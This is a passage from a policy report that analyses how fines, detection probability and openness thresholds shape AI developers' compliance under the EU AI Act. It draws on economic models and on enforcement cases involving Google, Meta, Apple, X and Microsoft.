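*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this condition to an Indian data law. In its example, compliance costs a company 10 crore rupees a year (a crore is ten million). The maximum penalty for inadequate safeguards is 250 crore, and the example adds a reputational loss of 100 crore. With a 15% chance of a breach that the regulator detects and punishes, not complying costs an expected 52.5 crore, so the company complies, as it would at any probability above 2.9%. The book concludes that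 the regulator's ability to detect breaches matters more than the size of the fine. But the example makes compliance more likely by assuming the maximum fine and a large reputational loss. If the fine were 25 crore and the company's reputation didn't suffer, it would comply only if the probability exceeded 40%.

Doubling the probability of a fine has the same effect on a risk-neutral developer as doubling its size. Becker shows that someone who dislikes risk responds more to the size of the punishment, while someone who likes risk responds more to its probability. A start-up whose investors expect most of their bets to fail may behave more like someone who likes risk. If so, a larger fine would be a poor substitute for more investigators, who raise the probability of a fine.

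Large fines appeal to governments because detection is expensive. Becker finds that when offenders are risk-neutral, the cheapest policy is to catch very few of them and punish those few very severely. *A Note on Optimal Fines When Wealth Varies Among Individuals* (1991) shows that the extreme version, a fine equal to everything the offender owns, is generally not the best policy when some offenders are much richer than others. The AI Act's proportionality requirement also rules out such a fine.

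*Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) models audits of companies that must remove people's data from trained models, and finds that raising the fine further adds little compliance past a certain point. The cost of each case is a separate reason to raise fines. Polinsky and Shavell (1990), in *Enforcement Costs and the Optimal Magnitude and Probability of Fines*, show that the best fine rises with costs that depend on the number of offenders, but not directly with fixed costs. By that logic, a fine should reflect the staff time an investigation takes but not the rent on the AI Office's building.

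### Fines larger than a developer's assets

A company can't lose more than it has. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone with assets of $30,000 who causes an accident and owes $100,000. That person will take no more care than if the bill were $30,000. Shavell was writing about accident liability, but the same limit applies to fines. If A is what the developer can pay, it will absorb the penalty when:

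q × (the smaller of F and A) < K

Suppose a start-up saves €2 million by publishing a systemic-risk model without the required testing, partly because it can release the model a month earlier. In the earlier staffing example, the AI Office had a 27% chance of proving a breach within five years. The table uses that figure and excludes any reputational loss.

| Start-up's assets | Fine | Most it can lose | Expected penalty | Cheaper choice |
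|---|---|---|---|---|
| €50 million | €15 million | €15 million | €4.0 million | Comply |
| €50 million | €5 million | €5 million | €1.3 million | Skip the testing |
| €5 million | €15 million | €5 million | €1.3 million | Skip the testing |

The Commission could deter the richer start-up with a fine above about €7.5 million. No fine would deter the poorer one at this probability. To deter it, the AI Office would need a better than 40% chance of proving the breach.

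A developer is also more likely to keep what it saves by neglecting some duties than others. If the AI Office catches it without technical documentation, it will probably have to write the documentation after all, so it has only delayed the expense. If it skips a test before publishing its weights, it keeps the month it gained, and testing afterwards can't prevent the release. Developers are therefore most tempted to neglect the duties that matter most for open-weight models.

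In Shavell's analysis, a company that is liable for every accident it causes takes too little care when its assets are well below the possible harm, but a company that can escape all liability by taking proper care will often do so even with limited assets. The AI Act's duties resemble the second case, because a developer that tests its model properly owes no fine. The €5 million start-up could never pay for a €1 billion catastrophe, but a credible threat of losing that €5 million could still make it spend €2 million on testing.

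A government could also require developers to hold a minimum amount of money or buy liability insurance. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that such requirements can improve decisions about risk but may exclude people who lack the money. Insurance helps when the insurer can observe how careful its customer is, and weakens the incentive to be careful when it can't. An insurer could ask for a model's test results before release, so insurance might work reasonably well for the duty to test. A minimum-asset rule would be harder to justify because it would shut out university groups and non-profits, which release some of the most open models.

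### A generalist, a specialist and a regulator

Becker's condition covers a developer that either complies or doesn't, whereas Qiu and colleagues consider one that can also avoid a cost by opening its model. In their two-player game, a generalist develops a general-purpose model, as Meta does with Llama, and a specialist adapts it for a particular use, as a maker of medical software might.

The game starts with a finished model whose baseline performance is α₀, and proceeds in this order:

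1. The regulator announces the openness threshold θ and the regulatory cost p of falling short of it.
2. The two companies bargain over δ, the generalist's share of the revenue that a closed model would earn.
3. The generalist chooses the model's openness ω, between 0 and 1.
4. The specialist decides whether to adopt the model and, if so, improves its performance to α₁.

Total revenue from the product equals α₁. The generalist's payoff is:

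U_G = [εω + δ(1 − ω)]α₁ − α₀ω − cα₁(1 − ω) − p

The generalist pays p only if ω is below θ. As it opens the model, it loses direct revenue (δ) and gains a reputational benefit (ε). It also pays a release cost of α₀ω for documentation and managing safety risks, so a stronger model costs more to open. Running the model costs c per unit of performance. The generalist pays most of this cost when the model is closed, because it hosts the model itself, and less as users run the model on their own machines.

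The specialist's payoff is:

U_D = [1 − δ(1 − ω)]α₁ − (α₁ − α₀)²/ω − cα₁ω

The specialist keeps the rest of the product revenue and pays for fine-tuning and its share of the running costs. Fine-tuning costs more with each improvement, and much more when the model is nearly closed, because the specialist then has little access to it.

The specialist improves the model until the last unit of performance brings in only as much as it costs:

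1 − δ(1 − ω) − cω = 2(α₁ − α₀)/ω

Rearranging gives its best response:

α₁ = α₀ + ω[1 − δ(1 − ω) − cω]/2

If ω is close to zero, α₁ is almost the same as α₀, so a closed model hardly improves. The specialist stays out if its share of the revenue would not cover the cost of running the model. Qiu and colleagues express this as a maximum openness of (1 − δ)/(c − δ), which makes sense only when c is greater than δ. Because ω cannot exceed 1, the specialist would stay out only if c exceeded 1, meaning that the model cost more to run than it earned in total revenue. In their examples c is never above 0.5, so the specialist always takes part.

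### Deriving the break-even penalty

A generalist that would rather keep its model closed has two main options. It can keep the model almost completely closed and pay the penalty p, or open it just enough to reach the threshold θ. Opening it only partway to θ makes little sense, because the generalist would still pay the penalty.

If it stays closed, with ω close to 0, it gets:

(δ − c)α₁ − p

If it opens to the threshold, it gets:

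[εθ + δ(1 − θ)]α₁ − α₀θ − cα₁(1 − θ)

Setting the two equal and cancelling the terms that appear on both sides gives the indifference curve:

p = θ(δ + α₀/α₁ − ε − c)α₁

If the generalist opens its model, it loses δθα₁ in revenue and pays α₀θ for the release, but gains εθα₁ in reputation and saves cθα₁ in running costs. The break-even p is the sum of the first two amounts minus the sum of the last two. The generalist keeps the model closed if p is below this value and opens it if p is above, provided that it can still make a profit.

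The formula uses the same α₁ on both sides, although the specialist improves an open model more than a closed one. It therefore counts improvements to the closed model that nobody would make, and slightly overstates the penalty needed.

### One penalty and two models

Suppose δ is 0.5, ε is 0.1, c is 0.01 and θ is 0.2, and two models have baseline performances of 1 and 5. The specialist adds about 0.06 to either model's performance if that model is open, and nothing if it is closed.

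| | Weaker model (α₀ = 1) | Stronger model (α₀ = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Generalist's payoff if closed, before p | 0.49 | 2.45 |
| Generalist's payoff if open | 0.24 | 1.08 |
| Break-even p, comparing payoffs directly | 0.25 | 1.37 |
| Break-even p, from the formula | 0.28 | 1.39 |
| Response to a p of 0.5 | Opens | Stays closed and pays |

A flat penalty of p = 0.5 is enough to make the weaker model's developer open it. The stronger model's developer would lose 1.37 by opening, so it pays the 0.5 penalty instead.

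The example keeps δ fixed, but in Qiu and colleagues' game the two companies bargain over it after the regulator announces the rules. A penalty tends to push δ towards 1. If δ reached 1, the break-even values would rise to about 0.36 and 1.87, and each developer would still respond to a p of 0.5 as it does in the example.

The assumed cost of release matters much more. It accounts for 1.00 of the stronger model's break-even p of 1.37. Without it, the break-even p would fall to 0.37, and a p of 0.5 would be enough for the developer to open both models. Uploading weights is cheap, but testing what hostile users could do with them is expensive, so the right release cost depends on how much testing the developer does. The stronger model would still need a larger penalty than the weaker one, but the size of the gap depends largely on the assumed release cost.

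The release cost also affects how well the model fits current releases. Qiu and colleagues support their model with data on older AI models, the stronger of which were usually more closed. With their release cost, the developer of the stronger AI model would not open it voluntarily for any reputational benefit they allow. Yet Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, which is close to the frontier. Without the release cost, a reputational benefit of less than half the maximum would be enough for the developer to open the stronger model.

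### Four outcomes of an openness rule

The rule can help both companies when the model is weak. In one of the paper's examples, α₀ is 0.1, and without regulation the generalist keeps the model closed and takes 53% of the revenue. With a threshold of 0.6 and a p of 0.05, the generalist opens the model. The specialist then raises performance from 0.10 to 0.27. The generalist's payoff rises from 0.048 to 0.058, and the specialist's from 0.048 to 0.109.

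This result depends on a new bargain in which δ rises from 0.53 to 0.97. If δ stayed at 0.53, the generalist would still open the model but would get only about 0.02, less than it got without regulation. The mutual gain may be uncommon in practice, because real open-weight developers rarely negotiate with the people who use their models. A hospital, for example, can download DeepSeek's weights without signing a revenue-sharing contract.

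With somewhat stronger models, a rule that works shifts value from the generalist to the specialist. For example, when the generalist opens the weaker model in the table above, it drops from 0.49 to 0.24 while the specialist rises from 0.50 to 0.62. The specialist gains less than the generalist loses, mainly because of the release cost. Qiu and colleagues compare this to Meta's release of Llama, which gave up licensing revenue and let others build derivatives such as Vicuna and Alpaca.

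If p is too small for the threshold, the generalist bears the cost and the model stays closed, as happens with the stronger model in the table. Qiu and colleagues call the result deadweight loss, because someone is worse off and nobody gets a more open model. When the companies can renegotiate, the specialist bears some of the loss through a smaller share of the revenue.

Finally, the generalist may withdraw. Suppose the regulator keeps p at 0.5 but raises θ from 0.2 to 0.5 for the weaker model. Staying closed then gives the generalist −0.01 and opening gives it −0.15, so it does better by not releasing the model. Under this stricter definition of open source, a policy that had succeeded produces the worst outcome for every player. Renegotiation might prevent this by giving the generalist more of the revenue.

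### Scaling the penalty

Qiu and colleagues recommend that regulators scale the penalty to features such as the model's baseline performance, so that developers of strong models can't treat it as a business expense. They also advise against spending much on enforcement where the threshold is out of reach, because checking more components of a closed model won't make it more open.

In the two-model example, the break-even p rises by about 0.28 for each unit of performance. A penalty set along this line would be enough to get both models opened, but for the stronger model it would equal about 55% of the generalist's revenue, or 15% if opening the model costs nothing. The AI Act's percentage cap on fines is 3% of turnover. The 55% and 15% figures depend on invented parameters, but they suggest that a fine of the usual size would rarely persuade a developer to give away a profitable model.

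Turnover is also only a rough substitute for a model's performance. A fine based on turnover rises with the size of the company, so a large group with a mediocre model can face a bigger fine than a start-up with an excellent one.

The advice on enforcement is sound if openness is the only goal. But a regulator may also want to check a closed model's documentation to learn, for example, how its developer tested it. If the AI Office stopped checking developers who were unlikely to open their models, it would lose information about the strongest models.

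### Lawful costs and fines

The p in the model combines two different things. A developer may legally keep a model closed in the EU if it writes the technical documentation and meets the other duties from which open-source developers are exempt. It risks a fine only if it fails to do so. A closed developer will choose whichever is cheaper, so the pressure on it to open the model is:

p = the smaller of K and q × (the smaller of F and A)

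The open-source exemption is therefore worth no more to a developer than the cost of the duties it removes, however large the fine. Suppose the paperwork costs 0.1 in the units of the two-model example. Raising the fine can make a closed developer do its paperwork, but it can't raise p above 0.1. That is below the break-even values of 0.25 and 1.37, so neither developer would open its model.

The difference between a compliance cost and a penalty also matters for judging the developer. If two developers stay closed, the one that files its documents has paid a compliance cost and obeyed the law, while the one that files nothing and sets money aside for a fine has absorbed a penalty. Qiu and colleagues treat both as the same p, so a regulator can't use their model to tell which is happening.

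A developer that is exempt because its model is open can still be fined if it neglects its copyright policy or training summary. The expected penalty reduces the advantage of being open.

### When the developer controls the evidence

In the model, the generalist always bears p when it falls short of θ. This assumption is reasonable for openness, because anyone can see whether a developer has published its weights, but it is a poor one for fines over missing tests or a false compute figure. If the AI Office had a 10% chance of proving the breach, the fine would have to be ten times the break-even p, or 13.7 for the stronger model, which is more than five times what the developer earns from it.

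Developers can also influence the probability. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, model a vendor that chooses how easy its product is to audit and how much to spend on reducing harm. Making the product easier to audit helps the vendor meet its customers' requirements but also gives a regulator more evidence, so the vendor discloses only the minimum that customers demand. Burnat and Davidson call this "proxy compliance" when the vendor also does less to reduce harm than would be best for society.

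In the paper's numerical example, the best level of harm reduction is 0.60. The vendor chooses 0.23 when switching costs are high and there are no independent audits. If customers can switch more easily, they monitor the product more closely and the level rises to 0.33. Adding strong independent audits raises it to 0.60. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show why paperwork can improve with little gain in safety.

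Open weights reduce this problem because outsiders can test the model and customers can move it to another host, but the developer still controls its own records. If it publishes the number of training tokens, outsiders can estimate its compute and ask why it hasn't notified the Commission. A developer close to 10^25 FLOP may therefore find it safer to withhold the number, especially if nobody penalises it for this. A higher fine for crossing the threshold without notifying the Commission makes withholding the number more attractive, unless the AI Office also enforces its requests for information.

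### Safety risks

Qiu and colleagues assume that more openness and better performance are generally good, though they acknowledge that a regulator must also consider safety. If releasing a model would seriously harm other people, a penalty that gets the developer to open it could leave society worse off.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models some of these missing effects. Keeping a model closed delays only people who can't get a similar one elsewhere. The paper's baseline assumes that sophisticated attackers find a substitute after 1.05 years on average and ordinary defenders after 1.43. After one year, 61% of those attackers and 50% of those defenders would have one, so an immediate release would make more difference to the defenders.

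However, it would make the most difference to opportunistic attackers, who have almost no other way to get the capability. The release also can't be reversed. Commey compares hosted access, a period of early access for defenders, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with few restrictions, and finds that each is best under some assumptions. The model's speeds are assumed rather than measured, so it is more useful for identifying what to measure than for deciding whether to release anything.

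Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, who co-wrote the openness model, also wrote a companion paper about safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) finds that a weak safety requirement can reduce safety if it applies only to the specialist. In a simple version of the paper's game, suppose each unit of safety brings in revenue of 2, which the companies split equally, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, each adds 0.5, for a total of 1.0. If the law requires the specialist's product to reach 0.8, the generalist can add nothing and leave the specialist to add the full 0.8. Total safety then falls to 0.8, the generalist's profit rises from 0.75 to 0.80, and the specialist's falls from 0.75 to 0.16.

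Laufer and colleagues find that suitable requirements on both companies avoid this and can benefit both. This is a reason not to leave safety entirely to the businesses that build products on open-weight models. It is less relevant to the AI Act's open-source exemption, which mostly removes documentation duties.

### Models above the systemic-risk line

In the openness model, developers' incentive to open a model comes entirely from avoiding p by reaching θ. The AI Act removes that incentive for systemic-risk models, because their developers have the same duties whether or not they publish the weights. If the stronger model in the two-model example is above the systemic-risk threshold and its duties cost 0.5, its developer gets 1.95 by keeping it closed and 0.58 by opening it. Raising the cost to 1 or 2 reduces both payoffs equally, so the developer still keeps the model closed. Once the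 cost passes 2.45, the developer withdraws.

Scaling p to performance, as Qiu and colleagues recommend, would therefore fail in the EU for the models that need the largest p, and would only make them more expensive to offer. Publishing the weights may also raise the cost of the duties, since the developer has to consider what other people could do with the model. For these models, the Act's incentives are at best neutral towards openness and may slightly favour staying closed.

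That is defensible if the upper tier is meant for safety. Becker's condition is the better guide for these duties. The Commission needs the expected penalty for skipping a test to exceed what the developer saves by skipping it. Whether the developer then releases the model's weights is a separate decision.

The exemption ends at 10^25 FLOP, which also gives open-source developers a reason to stay below that threshold. One that crosses it takes on the documentation and systemic-risk duties at the same time.

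### Openness and competition

A developer that obeys an openness rule may change its prices in response. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies an established developer, a business that adapts its model, and a rival developer that arrives later. The business learns from using the established developer's model, which makes staying with it cheaper. But the more the established developer publishes, the easier it is for the business to switch to the rival.

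The developer's openness falls and then rises as learning becomes more important. If learning has little effect, the developer opens the model fully, charges a high fee and accepts that the customer will leave. If learning matters more, it keeps the high fee but publishes less, to make switching harder. If learning matters a great deal, it charges a low fee and publishes more, because a customer that uses the model heavily now will probably stay.

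Requiring full openness can disrupt the low-fee strategy. The developer then expects to lose the customer anyway, so it raises its fee while it can. The table uses the parameters from one of Xu and colleagues' illustrations, with a learning effect of 0.26. Adaptation is how much the business invests in improving the product.

| | Developer chooses | Full openness required |
|---|---|---|
| Openness in the first period | 1.41 | 1.50 |
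| Fee per use in the first period | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| Adaptation in the first period | 5.4 | 3.1 |
| Adaptation in the second period | 13.6 | 14.1 |
| Total welfare | 159 | 154 |

The rule makes the model slightly more open, but the higher fee discourages so much early use that total welfare falls. Xu and colleagues call this an openness trap. It occurs under quite narrow conditions here, since with a learning effect of 0.25 the same rule would raise welfare from 145 to 154. The trap can also disappear if the customer's experience is useful with other models.

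Qiu and colleagues worry about a developer that pays and stays closed. Xu and colleagues assume that everyone complies and show that the results can still be disappointing. Both papers give a regulator reason to look beyond the number of models that meet its definition. Xu and colleagues leave out safety, compliance costs and the chance of detection, and they assume that the developer controls the price of its hosted model. But if the weights can be downloaded under an open licence, other companies can host the same model and undercut a high fee, so the trap seems less likely for open-weight models than for the partly open services that the theory describes best.

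The AI Act also requires much less than full openness. Most of the required documentation goes to the authorities or to businesses using the model, and rivals gain little from a confidential file. Xu and colleagues note that they haven't shown confidential disclosure to be better overall. But it would at least let the AI Office learn how a developer trained and tested its model without giving that developer the same reason to raise its price.

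## Which penalties have changed conduct under other laws

No fines are known yet for general-purpose models under the AI Act, so evidence on how companies respond to fines has to come from other laws. It suggests that the size of a fine often matters less than whether the regulator also orders a specific change and can credibly threaten worse consequences. Google redesigned its cookie banners after a fine of about 0.1% of its annual revenue, while Meta kept sending Europeans' data to the United States after a fine of about 1.1%.

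### A small fixed fine for late parents

The best-known evidence that a fine can backfire comes from ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) counted how often parents collected their children late over 20 weeks in 1998. In the fifth week, six randomly chosen centres began charging 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child when parents were ten or more minutes late, while the other four charged nothing. The six centres dropped the fine at the start of week 17 without explanation.

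| Average late pick-ups per centre per week | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–16 | Weeks 17–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres that introduced the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres that never had one | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Late pick-ups doubled while the fine was in force and stayed high after it ended. A babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour, and parents rarely came more than half an hour late, so the fine was about the market price of the extra care.

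Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that the fine gave parents information about the consequences of being late. The contract gave a closing time but no consequence for missing it, so a parent who was often late might have feared losing the place. Once the centres announced a fine, parents had reason to believe that nothing worse would happen, and they still believed it after the centres removed the fine. Gneezy and Rustichini don't claim that every fine works this way, and they accept that a very large one would probably have kept parents punctual.

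The evidence for the effect is mixed. *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005), a follow-up with ten centres, got the same result and found that the increase was largest among families who had often been late before, but it was not an independent replication. *Freakonomics asks why is there so much fraud in academia* (2024), a post on a statistics blog, quotes the research critic Nick Brown, who doubts that the original study took place exactly as described. In online surveys about a similar situation, a fine made respondents less willing to be late, and they returned to their earlier answers once it was removed, though people may not behave as they say they would in a survey.

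A fine had the opposite effect in Asnières-sur-Seine, a French town that began charging late parents at its 32 after-school centres in January 2013. *La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) found that late pick-ups fell from about 159 a month to 96. The charge rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and parents knew that the town could exclude a child as a last resort. The town had also consulted parents beforehand and explained how lateness affected staff. The study compares one year with the next in a single town, so it can't show which of these features mattered.

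### Data-protection fines

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has allowed fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover since May 2018. Companies reacted before regulators had imposed any large fines. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked the outside technology companies that more than 27,000 websites used, such as to show adverts. In the week after the law took effect, websites used 15% fewer of these companies for visitors from the EU. The overall drop had disappeared by the end of 2018, but the drop persisted for advertising technology, which regulators were scrutinising most.

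Websites may have been careful while they didn't know how strict enforcement would be, then relaxed when they saw little of it. Some may also have found lawful ways to use their old suppliers again.

Accounting Today's *Study finds GDPR reduced value but increased cybersecurity* reports a study in which companies subject to the law lost market value in the week it became enforceable but suffered fewer data breaches in the long term. These effects come from the whole law, including its security duties, so they don't show what the fines contributed. CNIL (2025), the French data-protection authority, explains that researchers need a credible estimate of what would have happened without the law, which is hard to construct when the law covers nearly every company in Europe.

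Across 25 announcements of fines, the fined companies' shares fell by about 1% more than expected within three days, and the loss in market value was nearly always far larger than the fine. For a company worth €50 billion, 1% is €500 million. This loss is a cost to the company, but it doesn't show that the company changed its conduct. Non-profits and unlisted start-ups have no share price, so they don't face this cost.

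TechRadar's *GDPR violations have cost companies billions since being introduced* lists Meta's €1.2 billion fine of 2023 as the largest. Amazon's €746 million fine was second, at about 0.2% of its revenue in the year before the fine. Meta had received six of the ten largest fines, and its total of €2.5 billion was roughly what it earned in one week of 2023.

The Irish regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion, the largest fine under the GDPR, for sending Europeans' data to the United States without adequate protection. It also ordered Meta to suspend the transfers within five months. The transfers continued, partly because the EU approved a new data agreement with the United States before the deadline, giving Meta a legal basis for them.

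The French authority had more success with Google. At the end of 2021 it fined Google €150 million under a national cookie law, because refusing cookies took more clicks than accepting them. Google had three months to fix this or pay €100,000 for each day after that. It announced a "reject all" button in April 2022. The daily charge was trivial for Google, but the order was precise and anyone with a browser could check whether Google had obeyed it.

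The change was also narrow, because Google fixed the banner without applying the same principle elsewhere. In September 2025 the authority fined Google €325 million, partly for steering people towards advertising cookies when they created accounts.

### Charges that grow while a breach lasts

The clearest example of periodic penalty payments under EU law involves Microsoft's duty to disclose information. In March 2004 the European Commission fined the company €497 million under competition law and ordered it to give rivals the technical information they needed to make their products work with Windows. Microsoft's first documents were inadequate, so in July 2006 the Commission charged it €280.5 million, or €1.5 million for each of 187 days. In 2008 the Commission added €899 million because Microsoft had charged rivals too much for the information. The EU's General Court later cut the 2008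 penalty to €860 million.

The periodic payments came to €1.14 billion, more than twice the original fine, yet Microsoft did not comply fully until October 2007. That was about a month after it lost its main court case, so the judgment may have mattered as much as the money. The daily rate was only about 1.5% of Microsoft's daily revenue.

The EU's newer platform laws allow daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily worldwide turnover. For Apple in 2025, that would have been about $54 million a day, and the total would have exceeded its €500 million fine within eleven days. The Commission does not appear to have imposed daily penalties in any of the cases below, so the evidence concerns only the threat of them.

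In December 2025 the Commission fined the social media platform X €120 million, the first fine under the Digital Services Act. According to BSS's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026), X had designed its blue checkmark deceptively, failed to be transparent about its adverts and denied researchers access to public data. X has since changed the label for users with checkmarks from "verified" to "premium".

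The disclosure failures have taken longer to address. In July 2026 the Commission accepted a plan in which X promised a better advert archive and free data for eligible researchers. EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts X plan to comply with EU's Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that X has six months to carry out the plan and must then submit an independent audit. The board of national regulators had judged the plan insufficient, mainly because of its audit measures. The six-month period had not ended by early December.

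X is also fighting the fine. It appealed in February, and the US Justice Department applied in September to support it, according to Cook and Chan (2026) in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*. A company can therefore change its conduct while denying that it broke the law.

In April 2025 the European Commission fined Apple €500 million, about 0.15% of its annual revenue, under the Digital Markets Act for restricting how app developers could point customers to cheaper offers outside the App Store. Apple had 60 days to comply or face periodic penalty payments. At the end of that period it announced a complicated new set of fees.

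Apple announced a fuller settlement in August 2026. *Apple caves on EU App Store fees to end the DMA fight* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Apple would drop three charges from 1 October, including one for each app installation. Its standard commission would fall from 30% to 26%, or to 15% when an app sends customers to the web to pay. The European Commission welcomed the rates, according to *Apple's long-running app store battle with the EU* (Lovejoy, 2026).

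Apple therefore changed its terms, but the new ones took effect about 17 months after the €500 million fine. The fine works out to about €29 million a month over that period. If the old terms earned Apple more than that, delay was profitable even with the fine. Apple had also just lost a separate case about whether the Digital Markets Act applied to its App Store and operating system (Telecompaper, *EU court dismisses Apple appeals against 'gatekeeper' status*), so it had less hope of escaping the law altogether.

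**Meta.** The Commission fined Meta €200 million on the same day because Facebook and Instagram users had to accept personalised advertising or pay for a subscription. In December 2025 the Commission announced that Meta would offer Europeans a choice of less personalised adverts from January 2026. Meta appealed against the fine. *EU court partially sides with Meta in blow to European Commission* (Euronews, 2026) reports that a court partly sided with Meta in a Digital Markets Act dispute in June, but that may have been a different case, so the state of the appeal is unclear.

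| | Fine | Appeal | Conduct by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | €120 million | Pending | Checkmark relabelled; advert and data measures still due |
| Apple | €500 million | Position after the settlement unclear | New fees since October |
| Meta | €200 million | Position unclear | Promised a choice of less personalised adverts |

There appears to be no public confirmation that any of the three companies has definitively paid its fine. A company that appeals a Commission fine can usually pay provisionally or provide a bank guarantee instead, so an unpaid fine doesn't mean the company is ignoring it.

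The Commission can also get companies to change their conduct without fining them. In November 2026 Meta avoided a fine by promising to make it easier to report illegal posts, which had sometimes taken users 20 clicks, according to CNA's *Meta avoids EU fine after pledge to make reporting illicit posts easier* (2026). In a competition case, the Commission ordered Meta to restore rival AI assistants' access to WhatsApp for up to three years while it investigates, according to MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

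### Inspections and effects on other firms

Environmental law offers the strongest statistical evidence because regulators inspect thousands of plants repeatedly and can measure their pollution. Gray and Shimshack (2011) reviewed this research in *The Effectiveness of Environmental Monitoring and Enforcement* and concluded that inspections and penalties substantially reduce later violations, both at the plants targeted and at others, and also reduce emissions.

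Shimshack and Ward (2005) measured the second effect in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, using data on water pollution from American pulp and paper mills. One additional fine reduced the violation rate across a state by about two-thirds in the following year. Almost all of the reduction came from the regulator's reputation, as other mills concluded that the regulator was serious about enforcement. Sanctions without a fine had no detectable effect. Shimshack and Ward later found that, in the same industry, even mills already within their limits cut their discharges after another mill was fined, presumably to leave a wider margin for accidents.

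If this holds in other industries, a fine can be worthwhile even when the company that pays it doesn't change its conduct, because it affects how other companies behave. Studies that look only at fined companies would then underestimate the effect of fines.

More inspections don't always help, however. In the Indian state of Gujarat, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (*The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, 2018) worked with the regulator to double the inspection rate at randomly chosen plants, but compliance rose only slightly. The extra visits were random and found fewer extreme polluters than the visits inspectors chose themselves. Duflo and colleagues estimate that inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

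The same researchers had earlier tested a change to private audits in Gujarat, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Plants normally chose and paid their own auditors, who systematically reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. The researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. The auditors became about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the plants then polluted less. Fines had not increased, but the plants could no longer rely on a favourable report.

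### Escalation and loss of market access

*Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) makes the classic argument for graduated sanctions. Some companies break rules because they don't understand them, some would comply if asked, and some comply only when breaking the rules costs more than complying. Punishing everyone immediately wastes money and loses the goodwill of the cooperative companies, but the rest will exploit a regulator that only persuades.

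They propose a pyramid of enforcement measures. The regulator starts with persuasion and escalates only if the company doesn't respond, first to warnings, then to civil penalties, criminal penalties, suspension of its licence and finally revocation. It moves back down when the company cooperates. Most cases should end near the bottom of the pyramid because companies know they could eventually lose their licence.

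Intermediate sanctions are important. If a regulator's only serious sanction is to close a company down, the company may assume that politicians would not allow it. A smaller sanction is a more believable threat because politicians are less likely to block it.

Some good evidence supports escalation. American regulators single out persistent air polluters as high-priority violators, who then face more scrutiny and higher fines. *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) estimates that pollution damage would rise by 164% if regulators stopped escalating but fined plants the same amount overall. This figure comes from a model fitted to plants' behaviour, not an experiment. *Testing Responsive Regulation in Regulatory Enforcement* (Nielsen and Parker, 2009) uses a survey of large Australian businesses about their dealings with the competition regulator. It found little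 sign that officials escalated as responsive regulation theory recommends, but some sign that businesses behaved better when officials did.

Shimshack and Ward's finding that only fines affected the mills is consistent with the pyramid, even though its lower levels involve no fines. Ayres and Braithwaite expect persuasion to work only when a company believes that penalties will follow, and a regulator that never fines anyone gives companies no reason to believe that.

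Loss of market access is near the top of the pyramid, and two Italian cases show how much its effect depends on the product. At the end of March 2023, Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. Within about four weeks, OpenAI had added privacy notices, an age check and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training, and had restored the service. It changed its conduct far faster than X, Apple or Microsoft did after their fines. In January 2025, the regulator issued a similar order against DeepSeek, which had replied that it did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to it. DeepSeek's app disappeared from Italian app stores, but Italians could still download the weights of its models.

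### Telling an absorbed penalty from a deterrent one

A company that pays a penalty may also change its conduct, so payment alone doesn't show that it absorbed the cost and carried on as before. An appeal doesn't show this either, as with X.

| Question | Sign of an absorbed penalty | Sign of deterrence |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company change what the regulator objected to? | No, or only the label | Yes, and outsiders can confirm it |
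| What did the company gain by delaying? | More than the penalty | Less than the penalty |
| What happened when the pressure eased? | The old conduct returned | The change lasted |
| Did a similar breach appear in another product? | Yes | The company had fixed related products unasked |
| Did companies that escaped a fine also change? | No | Yes |

A penalty can work in one respect but not in another. Google changed its cookie banner promptly after the first fine but breached the cookie rules again elsewhere, so the fine deterred the specific conduct but not the general approach. Apple made a substantial change but may have profited from delaying it.

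Meta's record is harder to judge. On 3 December 2026 the European Commission issued preliminary findings that Meta had not protected its users from scam adverts. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes this risk as largely unchanged over Meta's first four annual risk assessments. If the finding stands, Meta kept filing the required reports without fixing the problem described in them. The same could happen under any law that relies on companies' own risk assessments, including the AI Act.

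A penalty can also change a company's conduct only in the places it covers. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $17 billion and restrict teenagers' use of its platforms in about 50 US states and territories, according to The Brussels Times' *EU says Meta should step up teen protection following historic US fine* (2026). The next day the European Commission was still asking for the same protection in Europe. Meta evidently could make the changes, so their absence elsewhere suggests that it was responding to the US settlement rather than to a new view of what teenagers needed.

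Answering these questions requires a record of what the company did before the penalty and a comparison, such as similar companies that the regulator took no action against. The comparison is needed because the company may have been planning the change anyway. The day-care study had such a comparison, but the platform cases don't.

### Which findings apply to AI developers

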